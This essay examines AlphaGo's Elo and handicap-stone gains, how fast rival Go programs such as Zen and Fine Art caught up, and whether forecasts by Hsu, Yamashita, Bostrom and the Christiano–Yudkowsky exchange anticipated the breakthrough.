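### The jump to AlphaGo Fan and the climb to Zero

AlphaGo Fan was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, the best earlier program on the list. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, pointed out this gap within hours of the announcement in *Game Over*, a mailing-list thread that Coulom (2016) started. Over the next two years, AlphaGo gained another 2,041 points.

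DeepMind's conversion of 230 rating points per stone applies to amateurs, and Labelle's 300 applies to professionals. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, puts Master three stones above AlphaGo Lee. Their ratings differ by 1,119 points, which gives 373 points per stone.

| Step | Elo gain | Stones at 230 | Stones at 300 | Stones at 373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan | 1,211 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
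| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| AlphaGo Lee to Master | 1,119 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Master to Zero | 327 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| AlphaGo Fan to Zero, in total | 2,041 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Handicap games provide a check on the size of the jump to AlphaGo Fan. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones while keeping komi, a handicap of about three ranks, and won 77% of the games. That win rate corresponds to nearly one more rank. The version running on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games, which adds nearly one rank more. Together, these results put the many-machine version just under five ranks above Crazy Stone.

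DeepMind's ratings make AlphaGo look slightly stronger than its handicap results do. They imply that it should have won 89% of its four-stone games against Crazy Stone, where it won 77%, and 94% of those against Zen, where it won 86%.

Results against people suggest a smaller jump as well. Crazy Stone was about 190 points weaker than Franz-Josef Dickhut in 2014, and Dickhut was about two amateur grades, or some 500 points, weaker than Fan Hui. That puts Crazy Stone about 700 points below Fan, compared with 979 on DeepMind's list. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan, counting the informal ones, which puts it about 240 points above him. The total jump is then about 940 points, or four stones at 230 points each. Part of the difference from DeepMind's figure could be due to Crazy Stone having only five seconds a move in DeepMind's tournament, and four games against Dickhut are a small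 sample. A reasonable estimate of the jump is four to five stones.

Games against humans also give some support for the gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo won about four games in five against both Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, so in the five months between the matches it should have improved by about the difference between the two men's ratings, which is 617 points. On DeepMind's list, the gain is 595 points.

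There is no such check on the remaining 1,446 points, from AlphaGo Lee to Zero. A handicap stone is worth more rating points among stronger players, so the right-hand columns are probably more accurate here. If so, AlphaGo's gain between the Fan Hui match and Zero was closer to six stones than nine.

### How quickly rivals caught up

When the 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues was announced, David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, replied on the computer Go mailing list that in a year several programs should have similar techniques and strength. Lee and colleagues were less optimistic. They estimated that a team with four GPUs would need about a year to train AlphaGo's three networks, and more than six years to generate the self-play games for the value network.

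Zen's progress supports Fotland, although its developers had help with hardware from Dwango, a Japanese company. Around the time of the Lee Sedol match, Zen and Crazy Stone were both at 7 dan on KGS with neural networks, according to *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, a thread on a computer chess forum. In June 2016 Zen beat Takemiya Yoko, a professional 6 dan, with two handicap stones. Uberdude called this a first for a commercial program in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. In July Zen also beat Cho Hye-yeon, a professional 9 dan, with two stones. Other professionals still beat it at that handicap, including Chou Chun-Hsun, another 9 dan, in both July and August. Even so, Zen now needed only about two stones, down from four a few years before.

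Zen reached 8 dan on KGS in July 2016, apparently with a policy network but no value network. Its developers said at the end of August that they had added the value network, and by 11 September a new account running the same program had reached 9 dan. Zen ran on two processors and four GPUs, far less hardware than AlphaGo Fan used. It was playing at 15 seconds a move, and another forum member in yoyoma's thread guessed that it would rank about 400th among professionals at that speed, but 600th with half an hour each and 800th with two hours. Fan Hui was then 533rd, so by that guess Zen was still weaker than Fan in slow games, almost a year after AlphaGo had beaten him.

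Late in 2016 Zen played Cho Chikun on even terms, with two hours each, and lost 1–2. Cho was 60 and well past his best, but in March 2015 he had beaten Crazy Stone after giving it a three-stone handicap, so the best programs other than AlphaGo had improved by several stones in less than two years. Zen's result was not as good as AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui.

Two programs reached a clearly professional standard in 2017. In March DeepZenGo, the new version of Zen, won one game and lost two in a small world championship with the top players from China, Korea and Japan, where each player had three hours per game. A few days later, DeepZenGo and Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, each beat the professional 7 dan Ichiriki Ryo without a handicap. In June DeepZenGo won one game and lost one in another world championship, against professionals of 5 and 6 dan. In July Zen and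 the Taiwanese program CGI each beat Chou Chun-Hsun 2–0 without a handicap, less than a year after he had beaten Zen while giving it two stones.

On this evidence, rivals reached the level of AlphaGo Fan between late 2016 and March 2017, a year to a year and a half after the Fan Hui match. Fotland's forecast was about right if we count from the paper's publication in January 2016. AlphaGo's newer versions had a longer lead. Master won its 60 games two months before DeepZenGo lost to two of the three top players, and DeepZenGo had still not matched AlphaGo Lee's result against a player at that level. Fine Art may have been stronger than DeepZenGo, but one win against Ichiriki isn't enough to tell.

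### The server record after 2015

CGOS ratings are separate evidence that the new methods worked outside DeepMind. They come from games between programs by many authors, so the self-play problem affects them less, although programs that share methods may also share weaknesses. Yamashita credits deep learning for the big jump on the full board that began in 2016. His chart runs to July 2020, so some of the rise came after AlphaGo Zero.

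On the 9 by 9 board, the record hardly improved. Programs were already much closer to professionals there, and in 2009 MoGo won one of three even games against Fan Hui. But there was still room for improvement, since in November 2012 three professionals played two even games each against Zen and won all six. Neural networks may have helped less on the small board because it has fewer legal moves and shorter games, so tree search can look far ahead without a policy network to narrow its choices. Programmers may also have put less work into 9 by 9, since the prizes and publicity were for the full board.

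## The view that the trend pointed to it

When Zen beat Takemiya Masaki with four handicap stones in March 2012, it was about three and a half ranks weaker than a top professional, and programs had been gaining roughly a rank a year. Someone who extended that trend would have expected an even game with a top professional between September 2015 and March 2016. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol in March 2016.

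Extrapolating Zen's ranks on KGS gives nearly the same date. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, a gain of four ranks in three years. At that rate, Zen would have reached 9 dan, the level of top professionals on computer-go.info's scale, in 2015. The argument therefore depends on the narrow range of professional strength as much as on the rate of progress.

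These calculations are easy to do now that everyone knows which dates they should produce. Forecasts made before the match are a fairer test.

### Forecasts made beforehand

Feng-hsiung Hsu helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu wrote that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years".

Hsu extended a curve of computing speed rather than one of Go strength. Chess programs gained 200 to 300 rating points for each extra ply (one move by one player) they looked ahead. Deep Blue looked 12 plies ahead in every variation, so Hsu asked how fast a machine would have to be to do the same in Go. By his count, a Go position offers about 200 moves, but a program can skip most of them. Alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as another must be better, cuts the effective number of choices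 to about the square root of 200. Adding null-move pruning, which stops the search if a player could pass and still be well ahead, cuts it to about the fourth root of 200, or fewer than four moves. With both methods, a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 plies ahead in Go.

But it would not be able to judge the positions it reached. Working out which groups of stones would survive might require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 further positions each time. Hsu expected better hardware to make up the difference. He thought that one modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Joining 480 of them would give another factor of 100, and ten more years of progress in chips another 100, for a total speedup of a million times.

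AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie five months before Hsu's deadline of October 2017. But "within 10 years" would have been equally right if a program had beaten the champion in 2009. Hsu also had a stake in the forecast, because he was organising a student project to test the idea. His reasons were mostly wrong. He wanted to replace judgement with brute-force search, while AlphaGo relied on neural networks to choose promising moves and judge positions.

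Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the curve of Go programs' strength. Shortly before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that Yamashita had used the trend as of 2011 and "predicted a crossover point to superhuman Go in 4 years". That means 2015, one year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and two years before it beat Ke Jie.

Yamashita's forecast is the best result for trend extrapolation, because he named a date and worked from the record of play. However, programs didn't follow the path it implied. Zen had just climbed from 3 dan to 5 dan on KGS in ten months. A steady climb from there to superhuman play in 2015 would have taken it to about 7 dan in 2013, but Zen was still at 6 dan at the end of 2015. Brundage accepts that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had redone the calculation in early 2015. AlphaGo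 then closed the gap in one jump, which made the original date nearly right.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the third forecast in *Superintelligence* (2014). His table of game-playing programs gave Zen's rank as 6 dan in fast games as of 2012 and the recent rate of improvement as about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, programs "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". A decade from the book's publication would be 2024, or 2022 if counted from the 2012 rank.

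Bostrom's rate of progress was reasonable, but he greatly overestimated the remaining distance. Ten years at one dan a year is ten ranks, and a top professional is only three or four ranks above an amateur 6 dan. His table doesn't show his working, but counting every professional grade as a full rank gives about ten. With the usual conversion, his figures lead to 2015, or to 2016 if we subtract one rank because Zen earned its 6 dan in fast games. Measuring the distance correctly would have made his forecast the most accurate of the three instead of the least.

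| Forecast | Made | Date forecast | Compared with Lee Sedol match, Mar 2016 | Compared with Ke Jie match, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Oct 2007 | by Oct 2017 | within the deadline | within the deadline |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | about 1 year too early | about 2 years too early |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 2022 to 2024 | 6 to 8 years too late | 5 to 7 years too late |

All three forecasts are about beating the best humans, so the Fan Hui match doesn't settle any of them. The Ke Jie match is a stricter test than the Lee Sedol match. Yamashita's and Bostrom's forecasts have no margin of error, and Hsu's has a margin of a decade.

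Go players also made forecasts over shorter periods, which are easier to score. In June 2011, a poll in yoyoma's forum thread asked how long a program would need to reach a consistent 6 dan on KGS. Of the 30 voters, 19 chose less than a year, and Zen took a little over nine months. In yoyoma's March 2012 thread, most voters were much too optimistic about how soon a program would reach 7 dan. Forum members were looking at much the same curve both times, and it showed no sign that it was about to flatten.

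People noticed the slowdown while it was happening. In the October 2013 issue of the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, the professional player O Meien estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year since Monte Carlo methods arrived. But he added that they had come no closer to the top players in the past year, and that he didn't know whether the current approach would ever lead to a good match against professionals. *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) also reported slower progress over the past few years, after dramatic gains from about 2005. Forecasters in 2014 or 2015 therefore had to decide whether to count those flat years as part of the trend.

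### How the choice of dates changes the forecast

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that decision. The list of games on computer-go.info has MoGo beating Kim Myungwan with nine stones in August 2008 and Zen beating Takemiya with four in March 2012. The handicap fell by five stones in about 3.6 years:

rate = 5 / 3.6 ≈ 1.4 stones a year

years to an even game = 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9

Counted from March 2012, this gives a date of early 2015, or September 2014 if we treat four stones as three and a half ranks.

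If the forecaster waits until March 2015, when DolBaram beat Cho Chikun, again with four stones, the forecast changes. The handicap has still fallen by five stones, but over 6.6 years, so the rate drops to about 0.76 stones a year and the last four stones need another 5.3 years. The forecast is now between October 2019 and June 2020, more than five years later than the one made three years before.

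The starting date matters too. Crazy Stone beat Aoba Kaori with seven stones in December 2008, only four months after MoGo's win with nine. Someone who started from that game would have got very different results:

| First result | Last result | Stones a year | Even game with a top professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stones, Aug 2008 | 4 stones, Mar 2012 | 1.40 | Sept 2014 to early 2015 |
| 7 stones, Dec 2008 | 4 stones, Mar 2012 | 0.92 | early to mid 2016 |
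| 9 stones, Aug 2008 | 4 stones, Mar 2015 | 0.76 | Oct 2019 to June 2020 |
| 7 stones, Dec 2008 | 4 stones, Mar 2015 | 0.48 | mid 2022 to mid 2023 |

All four forecasts use real wins from the same list, but their predicted dates span almost nine years. The one closest to the Lee Sedol match is accurate only by luck, because it starts from a win over a professional 4 dan, ends with one over a 9 dan, and treats the two opponents as equally strong.

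A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the fit gives no estimate of its error. Yet each point is uncertain because it rests on a single win. If Zen's wins in 2012 overstated its strength by one stone, its true handicap was five stones. The rate of improvement from August 2008 then falls from 1.4 stones a year to 1.1, five stones remain instead of four, and the forecast moves from about the end of 2014 to 2016.

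All of these dates are for a top professional. Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, was about two and a third stones weaker on computer-go.info's scale. The fit from August 2008 to March 2012 projects an even game with someone at his level in 2013. Ending the fit in March 2015 instead moves the projection to late 2016 or the first half of 2017. AlphaGo beat him in October 2015, between the two projected dates.

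In 2012 a forecaster had to stop at Zen's win, because it was the latest result. Someone writing after 2015 who still stops there leaves out three years in which the handicap didn't fall. By then the steeper line had already proved wrong. Extending it put programs about even with Cho in March 2015, but Cho gave Crazy Stone a three-stone handicap and won.

A forecast made from the handicap record in September 2015 should have given a range of about 2016 to 2023. AlphaGo's wins over Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017 both fall near the start of that range, so the record did foreshadow them in a weak sense. But it gave no reason to think they were more likely in those years than in any other year of the range.

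### Christiano's estimate in stones

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in detail that the trend had pointed to AlphaGo. He expects AI to improve fairly steadily, as he thinks most important technologies have, and Yudkowsky had argued that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with that view.

Christiano applied Grace's figure of about one stone a year to the whole period from 1980 to 2015. He put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan. From DeepMind's ratings, he estimated that AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was four to five stones stronger, and he attributed one of those stones to more computing power during play. Four years at a stone a year would add four stones, so on this estimate AlphaGo Fan was hardly ahead of the trend. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger still, since professional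 grades are close together, and DeepMind could close that gap with more computing power. He concluded that beating the best human was not a big discontinuity.

The large lead appeared later, in DeepMind's 2017 ratings. Christiano read them as showing that DeepMind's best system had gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of them to computing power and estimated that the rest represented perhaps six years of progress. Because self-play probably inflated the ratings, he settled on a lead of about five years over the nearest competition.

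Christiano's starting level for 2012 was cautiously low, since Zen held 6 dan on KGS and its wins with a four-stone handicap implied 5 to 6 dan. A lower starting level makes AlphaGo's rise look larger, so he wasn't choosing figures to suit his argument. His rate of improvement is more doubtful, because he extended Grace's average, which ends in 2013, over years with no visible progress.

### The dispute over stones and Elo

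Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones rather than Elo, which he considered the obvious measure. He worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what a graph of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps, and whether professional grades are close together in Elo points or only in handicap stones. He also found it hard to believe that DeepMind's best system was eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, because he wouldn't have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. He thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan was an enormous leap for four years, and he wondered whether programs had been 5 dan only under narrow conditions, such as fast games.

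Christiano answered that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to what one stone is worth among amateur dan and strong kyu players. Yudkowsky accepted this. Christiano also pointed out that his graph predated AlphaGo, so nobody had designed it to make AlphaGo look predictable.

He was right about that. Grace and O Meien both measured progress in stones in 2013, and the Ing prizes had long used handicaps. Grace also warned in her report that progress which slows on one measure speeds up on another.

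Professional grades are also close together in Elo points. By the European Go Database's figures, each grade should be about 75 points above the one below it, which makes the range from 1 dan to 9 dan about 600 points. Fan Hui, a 2 dan, and Lee Sedol, a 9 dan, were rated 617 points apart, which fits these figures fairly well.

Yudkowsky was reasonably suspicious of Christiano's eight-stone figure, since the gain in actual handicap games was probably closer to six stones. But Christiano was not making a claim about handicap games.

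The size of the leap from 5 dan to the top depends on the unit. On computer-go.info's scale, it was four ranks in four years, the same rate as before. In Elo points, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 on DeepMind's list and Lee Sedol 3,525 on Coulom's. The gap is almost 1,600 points, or about 400 a year, twice the rate Christiano assumed. The two measures differ partly because Lee was much stronger than an ordinary 9 dan and partly because Crazy Stone had only five seconds a move in DeepMind's tournament. Ranks therefore make AlphaGo look more predictable than Elo points do, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

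Christiano's calculation relies partly on hindsight. The size of AlphaGo's lead and the figure of 230 points per stone come from papers that DeepMind published in 2016 and 2017. Only the rate of one stone a year was public beforehand. Christiano was measuring how far AlphaGo departed from the trend, and his result can't show what a forecaster in 2015 would have predicted.

### From five years to ten

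After the exchange about units, Christiano redid his calculation in Elo points:

1. DeepMind counts 230 Elo points as one stone, and he put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year.
2. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012.
3. At 200 points a year, 3,200 points would have taken 16 years.
4. They took about five years, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule.

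He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during play and some more for the bias of self-play ratings, which left a lead of seven to nine years. In a later addition, he raised his best guess to about ten years and agreed that this was a lot more than five. He also admitted that he had understated how much of the gain AlphaGo had needed just to reach Lee Sedol's level.

Christiano calls the system AlphaZero, but he used the ratings of AlphaGo Zero. Its rating of 5,185 is 3,256 points above that of the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so his baseline for 2012 seems to be a program from 2015. That is defensible if programs hardly improved between 2012 and 2015, as the handicap games suggest. Counting from 2015 instead gives 16 years of progress in about two, or a lead of 14 years before any deductions.

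The assumed rate makes an even bigger difference. Between 2008 and 2012 programs gained about 1.4 stones a year, or about 265 Elo points at the European conversion for players of that strength. At that rate the 3,200 points equal 12 years of progress, and the lead shrinks from 11 years to seven. Over the longer record the rate was much lower than 200 Elo points a year, because a rank is worth fewer points among weak players. A program that climbed one rank a year from 20 kyu to 1 dan gained only about 125 points a year. The 3,200 points then equal almost 26 years, and the lead grows to about 20. Christiano's ten years is a sensible middle figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

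He still held that programs had beaten the best humans only slightly early, and the figures mostly support him. He estimated that the best humans were five to seven stones stronger than the programs of 2012. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up between 2017 and 2019. In Elo terms, Crazy Stone was 1,600 points below Lee Sedol, a gap that would have taken eight years to close at Christiano's rate, until 2020. If we instead rate Crazy Stone by its results against people, it was about 700 points below Fan Hui and 1,300 below Lee, and the date becomes late 2018. On these figures, AlphaGo's win over Lee in March 2016 came one to four years early.

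AlphaGo kept improving quickly after it passed the best humans, so its lead could have been one to four years when it beat Lee Sedol and ten years by late 2017. About half of the 3,256 points are above Lee's rating. Christiano describes the program that played Lee as a slightly improved prototype that DeepMind was still developing fast, and says DeepMind had spent far more effort on it than anyone had spent on Go before. Even a forecaster who predicted the date of the Lee match exactly, and then assumed an improvement of one stone a year, would have expected the best program of October 2017 to be one or two stones stronger than Lee. On DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero was five to seven stones stronger.

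## The view that recombined methods broke the trend

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky responded the same day. He wrote that the result was a sign that powerful AI was close, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or robotic cars. He said it came "at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go", a judgement he attributed to DeepMind's paper. He also took it as evidence against the idea that AI abilities always stay on a smooth exponential curve, whatever new algorithms people find.

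The paper presented DeepMind's ten-year figure as a common belief, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, the blog post announcing the result, that "experts predicted it would be at least another 10 years". Neither statement relies on a fitted trend.

The record of play gives a smaller lead. Even the slowest trend line through the programs' handicap wins reaches an even game with Fan Hui in 2017 or 2018, two or three years after AlphaGo beat him. Elo ratings can give a larger one. AlphaGo Fan was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, which is almost ten years' progress at 125 points a year, the average for a program that climbs one rank a year from 20 kyu to 1 dan. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, it is six years.

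Yudkowsky returned to the subject in October 2017, after AlphaGo Zero, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. "Foom" is a nickname for AI that improves itself extremely fast. Yudkowsky had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. As he understood it, Hanson expected AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from different companies. But AlphaGo Zero was stronger than every earlier version, even though it used no human games and had one network instead of two.

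Yudkowsky wrote that in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, "just because that's what happens when you improve and simplify the architecture". This understates how strong they already were, since programs had been beating top professionals since 2012 when given four handicap stones. He also admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, so he was explaining the jump afterwards rather than forecasting it.

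Yudkowsky gave the general form of the argument in 2021, replying to Christiano's claim that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but those prototypes didn't fly at a slightly lower speed. Similarly, he said, you could find precursors for everything in AlphaGo, but they wouldn't form a smooth curve on a graph of Go strength.

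We can check two claims in this argument: that AlphaGo's parts were mostly old, and that a version missing one part would have been much weaker.

### Where the parts came from

Tree search dates from 2006, when Rémi Coulom used it in Crazy Stone and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the rule for choosing which moves to explore. Learning from self-play is older. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, and a later version came close to the best human players. Maddison and colleagues trace the same idea in Go to 1994, when Nicol Schraudolph and colleagues trained a small network on self-play to predict who would own each part of the board at the end of the game. Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo followed in 1996 and reached about 13 kyu on the full board.

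Several groups had also trained programs to predict the moves of strong players. Clark and Storkey and Maddison and colleagues list the earlier results:

| Date | Predictor | Expert moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Van der Werf and colleagues, small neural network | 25% |
| 2007 | Coulom, patterns from expert games | 35% |
| 2008 | Sutskever and Nair, small convolutional network | 34.6% |
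| 2013 | Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme, hand-made features | 40.9% |
| Dec 2014 | Clark and Storkey, 8-layer convolutional network | 44.4% |
| Dec 2014 | Maddison and colleagues, 12-layer convolutional network | 55.2% |
| Jan 2016 | AlphaGo's policy network | 57.0% |

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. Researchers had developed such networks for images, and in 2012 a large, deep one beat older image-recognition methods by a wide margin. Maddison and colleagues cite that result as a reason to try convolutional networks on Go.

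Even AlphaGo's combination of tree search and machine learning had a precedent. Crazy Stone had used a learned move predictor to guide its tree search since 2007, and AlphaGo used a much better predictor for the same purpose. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, nevertheless calls tree search the first major breakthrough in computer Go and its combination with machine learning the second.

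The value network was the newest part of AlphaGo. DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* describe it as the first strong position evaluator for Go, something people had thought impossible. The earlier networks of Schraudolph and Enzenberger had a similar task but came nowhere near professional strength.

DeepMind needed the other parts to make the value network, which was trained on games that an improved policy network played against itself. That improved network beat the original 80% of the time and, on its own, played at about amateur 3 dan. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) notes that the original network guided the search during matches because the improved one was worse at this.

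Yudkowsky was therefore right about most of AlphaGo, but his description of it as containing very little innovation is unfair to the value network.

### What AlphaGo lost without each part

DeepMind removed parts of AlphaGo and rated the reduced versions to measure what each part contributed. *Neural Networks for Chess* gives ratings of about 2,400 for the version that evaluated positions by playouts alone and about 2,200 for the version that used only the value network. Both versions kept the policy network and the tree search. The last column below applies the Elo formula to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908.

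| Program, on one machine | Elo | Expected score against Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo | 2,890 | 47% |
| AlphaGo without the value network | about 2,400 | 5% |
| AlphaGo without playouts | about 2,200 | 2% |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | under 1% |

AlphaGo without its value network was still the best Go program in the world, about 470 rating points stronger than Crazy Stone. Yudkowsky has compared such systems to a nuclear pile, which does almost nothing until it reaches criticality. His argument mostly fails if we care about playing strength. It holds if we care about beating a professional, because the version without a value network would have won only about one game in twenty against Fan Hui, compared with nearly half for the full program.

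We can also use the ratings to divide up the 1,211-point jump. AlphaGo's policy network and search put it about 470 points above Crazy Stone, the value network added about 490, and running on many machines added 250. This division is rough because the first share includes the effect of AlphaGo's graphics chips, and the shares would change if the components were added to the program in a different order.

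The first share can be checked against Zen, which apparently rose from 6 to 8 dan on KGS without a value network. At DeepMind's 230 points per stone, 470 points also equal about two ranks. Copying the methods public since December 2014 would thus have produced a clear improvement, but probably only about two stones.

Two changes to its network made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) reports that merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 Elo points, and switching to a residual network added another 600. Each change multiplied the odds of winning by about 32. Residual networks have shortcuts between layers, which make very deep networks easier to train. Microsoft researchers had introduced them for image recognition in December 2015, so this was again a borrowed method.

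These figures fit Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture well, though they come from games between versions of AlphaGo and may be too high. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economist's analysis, instead attributes much of Zero's gain to its larger network. Residual networks are useful largely because they allow more layers, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

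Most individual techniques help much less. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a later program that used AlphaZero's approach with many refinements. In two-day training runs, removing one refinement made KataGo take 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength, and removing another made it take 1.3 times as long. If their effects are independent, the two together cut training time by a factor of about 1.6.

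### Why parts can be worth more together

To find the best move in a hard position, a program must consider it and then recognise that it is better than the alternatives. Suppose an old program does each half the time. It then finds the best move in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of hard positions. A better policy network that raises the first chance to 90% brings the total to 45%, as does a better value network that raises the second chance to 90%. With both networks, the program finds the best move 81% of the time, a gain of 56 percentage points, compared with 20 for either network alone.

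The effect on results can be larger still. Suppose the program faces five hard positions in a game against a professional and wins only if it gets all five right:

| Program | Best move found | Games won | Elo relative to the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 25% | 1 in 1,000 | −1,200 |
| One better network | 45% | 1 in 54 | −690 |
| Both networks | 81% | 1 in 3 | −110 |

Counting wins would show almost no gain from the first network and a huge gain from the second. On the Elo scale, the first adds about 510 points and the second about 580. Elo is logarithmic, so gains that multiply the odds of winning add together. The Elo curve rises in fairly even steps if developers add complementary parts one at a time and publish a rating after each, but it shows a single large jump if they combine several parts before publishing a result, as DeepMind did.

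*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* objects that AlphaGo's parts were redundant in principle. With a perfect value network alone, the program could evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the best one. On this view, combining the parts helps only because each makes errors.

That is true, but all real networks make errors, and search makes different ones. Maddison and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes misjudged whether large groups of stones would survive, which tree search handles well. They called the two methods "largely complementary". If two estimates of the winning chance are each typically off by ten percentage points, and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by only about seven.

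In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, Chen, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) report that the program did better when it gave the value network more weight early in the game and playouts more weight towards the end. The best values of different settings also depended on one another, so adjusting them by hand one at a time, or in some cases even two at a time, could not reach the combinations that an automatic search found.

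*Recombinant Growth* (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, models invention as the pairing of existing ideas. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the combinations soon outnumber those anyone can try. Progress then depends on how much effort people can put into trying them. This model fits Go fairly well, because by the end of 2014 the main ingredients were public but few people had the time and computers to work on combining them.

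W. Brian Arthur, in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), argues that all new technologies are combinations of earlier ones. He describes a simulation, built with Wolfgang Polak, that combined simple logic circuits at random and kept the useful results as building blocks. Little changed for long periods, each of which ended when a new circuit made several others possible.

Under both theories, a flat rating curve can come before a jump because the methods that are later combined may be improving in other fields. Between 2012 and 2014, for example, the neural networks that Go programs would later use were getting better at recognising images. But neither theory predicts when the jump will come, and both would have fitted a breakthrough in 2020 just as well.

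### Was there a warning in December 2014?

A forecaster who followed move prediction instead of ratings would have seen a jump ten months before the Fan Hui match. Between 2003 and 2013, the best published accuracy rose from 25% to about 41%, or 1.6 percentage points a year. Maddison and colleagues then raised it to 55%. Under AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of seven or eight years. If the trend starts in 2007, when Coulom had already reached 35%, the rate is about one point a year and the discontinuity is about thirteen years.

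These accuracies are not strictly comparable. Sutskever and Nair gave their network the previous moves as well as the position, and its accuracy dropped from 34.6% to 21.8% without those moves. Maddison and colleagues also gave their network information about recent moves, while Clark and Storkey deliberately left it out. Part of the gap between the two 2014 papers may therefore come from this difference in inputs, though the jump is still too large to dismiss.

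Forecasting playing strength from accuracy is much harder. Maddison and colleagues tested networks of different sizes against GNU Go. The smallest predicted 37.5% of expert moves and won 3.4% of its games, while the largest predicted 55.2% and won 97.2%. That is a gain of almost 1,200 Elo points, or 68 for each percentage point of accuracy. On DeepMind's later rating list, Fan Hui is 2,477 points above GNU Go. If that rate had held, a network playing without search would have needed over 80% accuracy to match him.

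That would have been an unrealistic target. Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur and one of Maddison's co-authors, picked the expert's move only 52% of the time. AlphaGo's policy network was less than two percentage points more accurate than the 2014 network, so most of AlphaGo's advantage must have come from elsewhere. AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals in only about half of positions, even though it played far better than they did. Accuracy also didn't reliably indicate playing strength among the early networks. Clark and Storkey's network was 44.4% accurate and won 86% of its games against GNU Go, while one of Maddison's was 48% accurate and won only 62%.

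Maddison and colleagues also published a test of the network combined with search. With tree search and 100,000 playouts a move, their program beat the same network without search in 87% of games. The network alone had won 11% of its games against the program Pachi, which also used 100,000 playouts, and 12.5% against Fuego. In Elo terms, search added about 325 points to a network that had been about 360 points behind Pachi and 340 behind Fuego. The combined program was therefore roughly as strong as Pachi and Fuego, which were both well below Crazy Stone and Zen.

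This estimate is indirect, and the errors in each result could easily move it by 50 points or more. Still, a forecaster who did the calculation in December 2014 would have found the new combination no better than existing free programs. There was good reason to expect improvement, since the playouts were very simple and the network's output reached the search about 0.15 seconds late, during which the search ran thousands of playouts without it. Maddison and colleagues expected "considerably stronger programs" but gave no date or level.

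Clark and Storkey likewise proposed adding a network to tree search as the obvious next step, and said such a system might surpass existing programs. In *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*, a forum post about the two papers, an outsider also remarked that the approach looked as if it could be combined with tree search.

Journalists went much further. MIT Technology Review reported on Clark and Storkey's work under a headline about neural networks thrashing the best human players. American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) quoted the MIT article's opening line, that "one of the last bastions of human mastery" was about to fall. A blog post, *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go*, was more careful, saying that Go was about to be "completely upended" if the researchers were as close to success as the article indicated.

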